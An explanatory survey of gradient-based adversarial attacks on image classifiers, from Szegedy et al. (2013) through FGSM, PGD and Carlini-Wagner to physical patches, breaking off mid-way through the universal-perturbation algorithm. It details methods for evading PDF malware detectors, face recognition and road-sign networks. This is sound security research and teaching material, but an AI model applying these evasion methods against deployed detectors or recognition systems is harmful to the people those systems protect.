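# From Szegedy et al. (2013) to adversarial patches: gradient-based attacks confined to a small region of an image

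## Image classifiers, gradients and ways to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, and named such pictures adversarial examples. Adversarial patches came later and are much easier to see. A patch is a small region of the picture, such as a sticker, which the attacker can fill with any colours. Both attacks rely on calculating how the network's output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

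### From pixels to a loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Image files commonly store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that 0 is fully dark and 1 is fully bright. Neighbouring levels are then 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, and an 8-bit file discards anything finer, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2019) use CIFAR-10 to introduce the subject.

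An image classifier is a function from that list of numbers to a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only its value relative to the other logits matters. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. In a neural network, the function consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set during training, then adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

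The loss is a single number that is low when the classifier gives a chosen label a high probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The chosen label does not have to be the true one, so an attacker who wants a network to classify a photograph of a cat as "dog" can compute the loss for "dog" on that photograph.

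### The gradient that moves the image

A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. In training, the adjustable numbers are the weights. The training program repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss for the correct labels, while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

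In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write training and attack as two optimisation problems. Training looks for weights θ that minimise loss(θ, x, y) over images x with correct labels y. The attack looks for a perturbation δ, the change to the image, that maximises loss(θ, x + δ, y) while δ stays inside an allowed set Δ. Attacks differ mostly in their choice of Δ. The attacker needs little extra computation to get the gradient, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes slopes for the weights during training, also computes them for the pixels.

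A toy case shows a step with numbers. Krishna and Pratt (2026), in a course at the University of Washington, explain classifiers with a four-pixel image and three classes; three pixels and two classes are enough for an attack. Take the greyscale image x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and this classifier:

- cat logit = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃
- dog logit = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃

The cat logit is 1.7 and the dog logit 1.5. Softmax gives 55% for cat and 45% for dog, so the classifier outputs "cat". The attacker wants "dog", and the loss for that label is −ln(0.45), or 0.80.

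For a classifier this simple, the gradient of the dog loss is the cat probability times the difference between the cat weights and the dog weights, which is 0.55 × (4, −4, −2) = (2.2, −2.2, −1.1). A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, so the attacker can lower the loss by darkening pixel 1, brightening pixel 2 by the same amount, and brightening pixel 3 by half as much. With a step length of 0.02, the perturbation is −0.02 times the gradient, or r = (−0.044, +0.044, +0.022), and the new image is (0.556, 0.344, 0.522). The cat logit is now 1.50 and the dog logit 1.70. The loss for "dog" drops to 0.60, and the classifier labels the image "dog" with 55% probability.

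The change had its effect because of its direction. If the attacker had instead brightened pixels 1 and 2 by 0.044 each and left pixel 3 alone, both logits would have risen by 0.044 and "cat" would have kept its whole lead. Random noise is mostly ineffective for the same reason. According to the MIT notes, it turns an image into an adversarial example only a small fraction of the time, whereas steps along a computed direction do so routinely.

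Unlike the toy example's logits, a real network's logits are not linear functions of the image, so the gradient gives the slope only at the current image. An attacker who wants to go further has to take a small step and compute the gradient again. The local slope still carries a lot of information. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses the gradient of a class score to rank pixels by how strongly a small change to each one affects the score.

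The other difference is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and a shift of one brightness level each, which is too small to notice in any single pixel, the score moves by about 12m.

### Four ways to measure a change

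How large was the perturbation r = (−0.044, +0.044, +0.022)? That depends on the measure, and researchers use four:

- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes: 0.044 + 0.044 + 0.022 = 0.110.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares: 0.066.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change: 0.044.
- L0 is the number of entries that changed at all: 3.

L1, L2 and L∞ are all p-norms. For a number p of at least 1, the p-norm of a list v is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling every change doubles the other three measures but leaves L0 unchanged.

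Researchers calculate these distances differently, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, no matter how many of its three values change, while Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, count each non-zero entry. For L2, Szegedy and colleagues divide the distance by the square root of the number of pixels, so their figures are much smaller than plain L2 distances for the same images.

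An attack usually has a norm budget, a cap on one of these measures over the whole image. A common L∞ budget allows each value to change by at most 8/255. The box constraint separately requires every value of the altered image to stay between 0 and 1. This keeps the result a valid image but does not otherwise limit the change, so a black pixel may still turn white.

The choice of measure decides which changes count as small. Take a 32 by 32 colour image and alter it in three different ways. (For the whole-image changes, each value moves up or down, whichever way has room.)

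| Change | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L0 (values) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/256 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.004 | 3,072 |
| Every value moves by 1/16 | 192 | 3.46 | 0.063 | 3,072 |
| A black square of 2 by 2 pixels turns white | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | 12 |

The white square has the same L1 size as a shift of less than one brightness level everywhere, but its L∞ size is 256 times larger. Its L2 size equals that of the 1/16 shift, although that shift has sixteen times the square's L1 size. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the faintest change but not the square, and an L0 budget of 12 values does the reverse. None of the four measures depends on where the changes are, so scattering the square's twelve values across the picture would leave all four unchanged. A norm budget alone therefore cannot specify that an attack must stay in one place.

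Attacks can succeed under an L1 budget whether they spread their changes or concentrate them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested three established L1 attacks that tend to put large changes on few values. They kept the budget and added a cap on how far any one value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' original success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a cap of 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate from 89% to 85%. The concentration therefore came mostly from how the optimisers worked, and the attacks did not need it, at least on ordinary networks. Results were more mixed for networks trained on adversarial examples.

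The optimiser has to work under the cap from the start, though, because trimming a finished perturbation to fit can make it nearly useless. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed perturbations this way, the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when the attack respected the cap throughout.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this kind measures human perception perfectly, and they use the standard ones mainly because earlier work did.

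### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label, as in the toy example, and an untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct one. The two aims are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 999 answers count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. A success rate, the share of test inputs on which an attack achieves its aim, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attack was targeted.

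The toy attack also needed the weights. An attacker who can read a model's parameters and compute its gradients has white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition, and justifies studying such a strong attacker as a worst-case test. An attacker with black-box access has no parameters or gradients and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can still estimate the gradients by trying small changes to the input. Recent methods that use only the final label typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

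The remaining method requires no queries. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and then presents it to the victim, the model under attack. If the example also fools the victim, it has transferred. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that transfer is the realistic threat to most deployed systems, since their owners guard the parameters and can limit the rate of queries. That seems right for closed systems, but it does not cover products built on models with public weights, because anyone can download the parameters a white-box attack needs.

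Images altered to fool one network can also fool others, but an attack's white-box success rate, measured on the network whose gradients it used, is a poor guide to how often this happens. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran a large set of untargeted attacks under identical conditions, using 1,000 images and changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. A basic attack that took ten gradient steps on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images. The same altered images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 36.5%, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design, on 7.5%. Methods designed for transfer do far better. One of them, GRA, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT, with a slightly lower rate of 97.5% on ResNet-50.

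### The two cases

The two attacks compared below both use the input gradient and obey the box constraint, but they differ in the allowed set Δ. The first may change every pixel but must keep the total change small, as Szegedy and colleagues did under L2. The second may change only a small region, but it can give the pixels there any valid colour. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) took the second approach, dropping the requirement that the change be subtle and replacing part of the image.

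## The 2013 method and the gradient steps that followed

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the picture closest to a given photograph that the network would put in a class of their choice. Take an image x made up of m numbers, a classifier f that returns a label, and a target label l. The perturbation r they wanted solves this problem:

- minimise ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l
- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

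Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. The second line makes the attack targeted, and the third is the box constraint. The optimiser keeps perturbations small by minimising their norm, with no fixed norm budget, so an image that is harder to move into the target class gets a larger perturbation.

### Trading the condition for a penalty

The condition f(x + r) = l gives an optimiser nothing to follow. As the pixels shift, the label stays the same and then flips all at once, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for the target label, which changes smoothly, and solved

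minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The first term penalizes changes to the image, and the second penalizes a low probability for the target label. The positive number c sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Szegedy et al. (2013) solved this problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. Suppose the slope along one pixel is −2.0, and it becomes −1.5 after the pixel's value increases by 0.1. The slope has changed by 0.5, so at that rate it will reach zero, at the minimum, after a further increase of 0.3. Plain gradient descent uses only the latest slope, and the user has to choose the step length. A full table of curvatures for m pixels has m² entries, which is 614,656 even for the 28 by 28 greyscale images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. L-BFGS avoids the table by storing only its last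 few steps and how the gradient changed over each. The box-constrained version also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

The three-pixel classifier from the previous section shows what c does. Its cat logit leads its dog logit by 4x₁ − 4x₂ − 2x₃, which is 0.2 for the image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). The list (4, −4, −2) has an L2 length of 6, so the border between the two labels is 0.2/6 = 0.033 away at its closest. (The gradient step worked out earlier had a length of 0.066, twice what the attack needed.) Solving the penalty problem for several values of c gives:

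| c | L2 size of r | Probability of "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 45% | cat |
| 3.15 | 0.017 | 47.5% | cat |
| 2.9 | 0.044 | 51.7% | dog |
| 1.5 | 0.216 | 75% | dog |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 90% | dog |

At c = 4 the penalty on changing the image is so large that the optimiser leaves it unchanged. The attack starts to work as c drops below 3, where the size of r approaches the true minimum of 0.033. By c = 0.6 the penalty is small enough that r is twelve times as large as necessary. The smallest perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still succeeds.

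Szegedy and colleagues write the opposite, that they searched for the "minimum c>0" at which the attack succeeds. That cannot be meant literally, because in the example every c below 3 works, so there is no smallest one, and lowering c only makes the change bigger. The phrase would be correct if c multiplied the loss, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's later version of the problem, where they do look for the smallest c that works. When they restate the 2013 attack, c still multiplies the distance, and they describe the search as solving the problem repeatedly for different values of c, for instance by bisection, until the distance is as small as possible.

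This procedure finds the exact answer for a convex loss, which has a single valley. The three-pixel loss is convex, but a neural network's loss generally is not, so the 2013 method may miss the smallest perturbation and gives only an upper limit on its size.

Szegedy et al. (2013) specify an optimization problem and a solver, L-BFGS, which computes many gradients as it runs. They give no formula for a single gradient step. The method of nudging each pixel once in the direction of the gradient's sign came a year later.

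### What the 2013 attack achieved

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye for every image they tried on every network they studied. Their best-known examples made AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, classify a varied set of photographs as "ostrich". They chose these examples at random, with no later selection. The average distortion over 64 examples (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.006508, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

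The MNIST networks needed larger changes. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average minimum distortion that brought a model's accuracy on its training images down to 0%. It was 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers, or roughly 15 brightness steps per pixel, and 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 for three linear classifiers. The linear classifiers differed in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and a heavier penalty meant the attack needed a larger change. But the most heavily penalised classifier also got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong, against 7.4% for the least penalised. Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly after Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 had left them hardly readable.

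Szegedy et al. were most surprised that adversarial examples transferred between models. They had expected the exact shape of a minimal perturbation to depend on the particular training run. To test this, they fed examples made for each of six MNIST models to the other five. The two networks with hidden layers misclassified between 2% and 48% of the examples made for other models, but made no errors under Gaussian noise of size 0.1. The highest error rates came from examples made for the most heavily penalised linear classifier, and these examples were also the most distorted. Error rates on that classifier mean less because it already misclassified 21% of its unaltered training images.

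In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on one half, and network C, built like A, on the other. Then they perturbed the test images for each network in turn and tested all three networks on them. The table lists the error rates.

| Images perturbed for | Network A | Network B | Network C (other half) |
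|---|---|---|---|
| A, minimum distortion | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B, minimum distortion | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C, minimum distortion | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At minimum distortion, adversarial examples transfer only weakly between the halves. They produce error rates of 5% to 8%, compared with 2% to 3% for noise and about 2% on the ordinary test set. Szegedy and colleagues' phrase "a relatively large fraction" fits the enlarged perturbations much better. Those probably transfer better because a minimal perturbation only just crosses one network's decision boundary, while another network's boundary lies a little further on in a similar direction. A somewhat larger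 version of the same perturbation would then cross both. An attacker who wants transfer should therefore not minimise the perturbation.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how far each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change, as a first step towards guarantees.

### Gradient descent against malware detectors

A second group arrived at gradient-based attacks in the same year. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wanted to know how easily someone could slip a malicious file past a learned detector. Their detector computes a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and the attacker solves

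minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original file and d measures the distance from it. The algorithm computes the gradient of g, scales it to length 1 and takes a small step against it. If the result is further than d_max from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats this until g stops falling. Biggio and colleagues mention L-BFGS as an alternative, but they chose gradient descent.

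They demonstrated it on MNIST by making a linear classifier classify a "3" as a "7". The attack could change the image by a total of 5,000 grey levels, distributed in any way across the 784 pixels, and it used 10 of them per step. A separate constraint kept the pixel values between 0 and 1. The final image looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably misclassified it.

The main test was on PDF files, which the detector represented by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF but cannot safely remove them, so the counts could only increase. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. Hiding the detector's parameters hardly helped, because attacks computed on a surrogate trained on 100 files worked almost as well. Neural networks were harder to evade because their score was so flat far from the decision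 boundary that the gradient was close to zero and the attack could not make progress. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files. This gave the optimiser a usable gradient, and the attack then evaded the networks as well.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the two discoveries as parallel. Szegedy's group was trying to visualise what networks had learned and expected the optimiser to visibly alter the background or the object. The security researchers belonged to a line of work on fooling spam filters that goes back to 2004.

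Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces a given outcome, whereas Biggio and colleagues limit the change and look for the most extreme outcome within that limit. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and still sorts such attacks into these two families. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, and the transfer table supports them. They argue that a minimal change is a good way to measure how sensitive a network is, but that a real attacker would use all the freedom available to make the error as confident as possible.

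### One step along the sign of the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested training networks on a constantly renewed supply of adversarial examples, but L-BFGS was too slow for this. Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear argument to derive a method that needs only one gradient.

A linear score w·x is the sum of each pixel times its weight, so adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η = Σwᵢηᵢ. If each pixel may change by at most ε, pixel i can raise the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is the εmn of the previous section. Chan (2020) proves the same result in lecture slides using Hölder's inequality, by which w·η cannot exceed the largest |ηᵢ| times the sum of the |wᵢ|.

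A network's loss is not linear, but close to the image x it is approximately loss(x) + η·∇loss, where ∇loss is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient takes the place of the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε·sign(∇loss)

An untargeted attacker adds this step, computed for the correct label, and a targeted attacker subtracts it, computed for the target label.

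In the three-pixel example the gradient for "dog" was (2.2, −2.2, −1.1), so the targeted step is (−ε, +ε, +ε). It reduces the cat's lead of 0.2 by ε(4 + 4 + 2) = 10ε and reaches the border at ε = 0.02. The shortest perturbation in L2 was (−0.022, +0.022, +0.011), which changes the third pixel less because that pixel has less effect on the lead. Of all perturbations that reach the border, the sign step has the smallest maximum change to any pixel (0.020, against 0.022 for the L2 perturbation), and the L2 perturbation has the smallest L2 length (0.033, against 0.035 for the sign step).

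For a linear classifier with two classes the step is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and the sign step at ε = 0.25 raised that to 99%. It also worked on models for which it is only an approximation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a linear softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a type with hidden layers, got 89.4% wrong with 97.6% confidence. On CIFAR-10 a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. (They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images first, so that 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.)

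The faster method made larger changes to the image. On MNIST it moved every pixel by 0.25, a root-mean-square distortion about four times what L-BFGS needed, and the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. On an ImageNet photograph, an ε equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

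"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes the success of its crude fast gradient sign method as evidence for the linear explanation. Szegedy et al. (2013) had pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever hit. If linearity is the cause, adversarial examples lie along whole directions, and different networks trained on the same task share these directions because they learn similar weights. The experiments fit this explanation well but don't prove it, because a loss can be nearly linear close to an input and still curve farther away.

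### Two different boxes, and many small steps

The word "box" has two meanings in these papers. In "box-constrained L-BFGS", the box is the valid pixel range, which is the same for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues also use the term "max norm box" for the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. This second box is a norm budget centred on the original image, and the 2013 attack did not have one.

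In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use a single clipping rule to keep each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, while one that starts at 250 may end anywhere from 234 to 255. Their basic iterative method moves each pixel by one level along the sign of the gradient, clips the result, computes a new gradient and repeats. At ε = 16 it takes 20 steps.

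*DeepFool*, another attack paper of the period, had criticised the single step as a coarse approximation that often misses the best perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the network Inception v3. Even at ε = 2, a single step halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then changed little until ε reached about 32, and beyond that it fell mostly because the noise was ruining the images for people as well. Repeated steps lowered accuracy more than a single step at every ε below 48. A targeted version, which aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, eliminated most correct classifications at small ε.

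Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its general form, projected gradient descent or PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇loss(xₜ)))

Here α is the step length, and the projection Π moves the result to the nearest image in the allowed set. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value. The fast gradient sign method is one such step with α = ε. Mądry and colleagues also start from a random point inside the allowed set and may restart from several. Biggio and Roli point out that the 2013 attack on PDF detectors had already used projection.

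PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss that is well below the highest one. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around a single image, and repeated the test for several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD. Restarts can still make the attack somewhat stronger. On an MNIST network trained to resist it, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 90.4% after the best of 20 runs.

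Their results also show that a one-step test can overstate a network's robustness. A CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. When the attack could change pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255, the network's accuracy was 56.1% against one sign step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD.

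Taking only the sign of the gradient discards its magnitude, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) compared the repeated sign step with the losses behind the L-BFGS attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, holding the total perturbation equal. The sign step needed the most iterations of the three, despite its reputation for speed.

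### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the 2013 question of the smallest change and reworked each part of the answer. Their first concern was the pixel range. They tried three ways of respecting it:

- Clip the image after every step. This can upset optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of their previous steps, because the clipped image is no longer where the optimiser had put it.
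- Let the pixel variable roam freely and clip it only inside the loss. A variable that has wandered well past 1 then has a slope of zero, and the optimiser has no signal to bring it back.
- Write each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimise v, which can be any number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. At v = 0 the pixel is 0.5, at v = 1 it is 0.88, and at v = 3 it is 0.998.

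The last method leaves no constraint to enforce, so it works with any optimiser. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step lengths.

The choice of loss mattered more than the tanh substitution. Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. This loss stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ, which leaves the optimiser to shrink the perturbation. With κ set to 0, the target only has to lead. A larger κ requires a more confident misclassification, which is also more likely to transfer to other models. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with this loss and the tanh substitution, and 4.35 with cross-entropy. Replacing the substitution with simple clipping after each step gave a similar result, 3.41.

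It is less clear why cross-entropy does worse. Carlini and Wagner attribute it to a gradient that is tiny near the original image and grows enormously as the image approaches the target, so that no single value of c works throughout the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues derive nearly the opposite, that the cross-entropy gradient is large at the start and vanishes once the network is confident of the target. The three-pixel classifier fits their result, since its gradient is the cat probability times a fixed list of numbers.

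The search takes far more computation than the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient. In these comparisons, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps for each. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, one step, repeated steps and Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack all succeeded on every image, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.004. With a random target among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, one step succeeded on 2% of images, repeated steps on 99% with an average largest change of 0.01, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100% with 0.006. Changes this small are close to the 1/255 spacing between levels in an 8-bit file, so they rounded each image to valid levels before counting a success. If rounding made the attack fail, they repaired it one pixel at a time.

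The new loss also defeated defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one and had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the logits roughly 80 times larger. The softmax probabilities were then so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero in floating-point arithmetic, and L-BFGS stopped at its starting point. An attack on the logits still found an adversarial example for every image.

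One of Carlini and Wagner's three attacks minimises L0, the number of altered pixels. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. Then it freezes the pixel that contributed least to the result and runs the attack again, repeating this until the attack fails. On Inception v3 it changed an average of 410 pixels out of 89,401 to reach a random target, and 48 to cause any error. Those pixels can lie anywhere, and the algorithm picks a different set for each image. The box constraint can keep an attack in one place. Biggio and Roli note that it can have separate limits for each pixel, and that setting both limits to the pixel's original value freezes it, so that only a chosen region of the image can change.

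## From a whole-image change to a patch that works anywhere

Five changes turn the 2013 problem into the objective that Brown and colleagues used for their patch. The patch attack confines the change to a region, replaces the pixels there instead of adding to them, drops the penalty on the size of the change, trains on many images at once, and averages over many positions, sizes and angles. This order is more logical than historical, because a 2016 attack on face recognition already had most of the five in some form. In his lecture slides *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer lists the steps he and his colleagues took to build that attack, and step zero is "Start with Szegedy et al.'s attack".

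In its penalty form, that attack is

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, ŷ), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1 for every pixel value.

From here on, l stands for a location instead of the target label, which is now written ŷ. The letter m stands for a mask instead of the number of values in an image.

### Confining the change with a mask

The per-pixel box constraint that Biggio and Roli mention can confine an attack to one region of an image by freezing every pixel outside it. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) included this option in a projected gradient attack on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot, in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* They suggested that an attacker could use it to design a sticker for an object. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, builds its patches the same way.

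A mask m confines the change r to one region of the image x. The mask is an array the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and a 0 everywhere else. The altered image is x + m⊙r, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so r has no effect on the loss wherever m is 0.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, gave the region the shape of a pair of glasses. They wanted to make a face-recognition network mistake one person for another by controlling only what that person wore. The frames covered about 6.5% of a 224 by 224 image, or roughly 3,300 pixels. In digital tests, changing only the frames made the network misidentify the wearer in every attempt. When the attack aimed to make the network identify the wearer as a specific, randomly chosen person, it succeeded every time on networks that could recognise 10 and 143 people, and 91.67%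 of the time on a network that could recognise 2,622. Sharif and colleagues suspect that, with so many identities, other people's faces lie between some attackers and their targets, so the image has to cross several class boundaries to reach the target.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put their mask on a stop sign. They had noticed that its position affected the attack's success rate, so they used the optimiser to choose where to put it. They first ran the attack with a mask over the whole sign and an L1 penalty, which favours large changes in a few places. Those places showed where the classifier was most vulnerable, so they put smaller masks there and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty.

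Eykholt and colleagues printed the result as black and white stickers and put them on a real stop sign. A road-sign network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video taken in a moving car. Stickers in the shape of the words LOVE and HATE worked from only 10 of the 15 positions. But they had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the first stickers' success rate against the same network averaged 70%.

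### Replacing pixels and dropping the norm penalty

A sticker hides whatever is behind it. The formula for this is

x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p,

where p holds the patch's own pixel values. The first term keeps the image outside the region, and the second fills the region with the patch.

For a single image, replacement can produce the same pictures as addition with no limit on magnitude, because adding r = p − x inside the mask gives p. The two differ when the same perturbation is used on several images. Adding 0.5 turns a pixel of 0.2 into 0.7, but it turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.3, which the program clips to 1, whereas a patch pixel of 0.7 is 0.7 on both images. Someone who prints a sticker knows its colours but may not know what it will cover, so replacement is the better model of a printed object.

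The formulas for both early physical attacks add the change to the image. In practice, Sharif and colleagues replaced part of the image, since they drew the frames onto the face in a solid colour such as yellow and then adjusted the frames' colours by gradient descent. Eykholt and colleagues' formula adds a masked perturbation to the sign and keeps a penalty on its norm.

That penalty makes sense for an attack meant to be invisible, but very small changes are unlikely to survive printing. Sharif and colleagues dropped the norm term and kept only the loss. Even so, when their attack could alter the whole face, it changed pixels by an average of only 1.7 brightness levels. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so they judged that such an attack would probably fail outside the computer. Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to hide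 the change, because many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who see a patch may mistake it for art.

Replacement makes a norm budget awkward in any case. The change to the image is m⊙(p − x), so its size depends on what the patch covers. A white patch is a large change on a dark wall and no change at all on a white one. The pixel range remains, and it now applies to the patch directly:

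minimise loss((1 − m)⊙x + m⊙p, ŷ), subject to 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

Removing the penalty also removes the constant c, so the attacker no longer has to solve the problem repeatedly to find the best value of c.

### One perturbation for many images

The formula still contains one particular photograph, x, but two photographs of the same face are never quite alike. Sharif and colleagues therefore took 30 to 50 pictures of each attacker and minimised the sum of the losses over all of them. The resulting frames worked on new photographs of the same person. Bauer's slides describe a later version trained on pictures of many people, in which a single pair of glasses let more than half of a test population avoid recognition, and a set of five pairs let more than 85% do so.

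Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation v that would work on almost any photograph. They set a norm budget for v and a target for the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when v is added. Their algorithm builds v up piece by piece:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next training image xᵢ. If adding v already changes its label, skip it.
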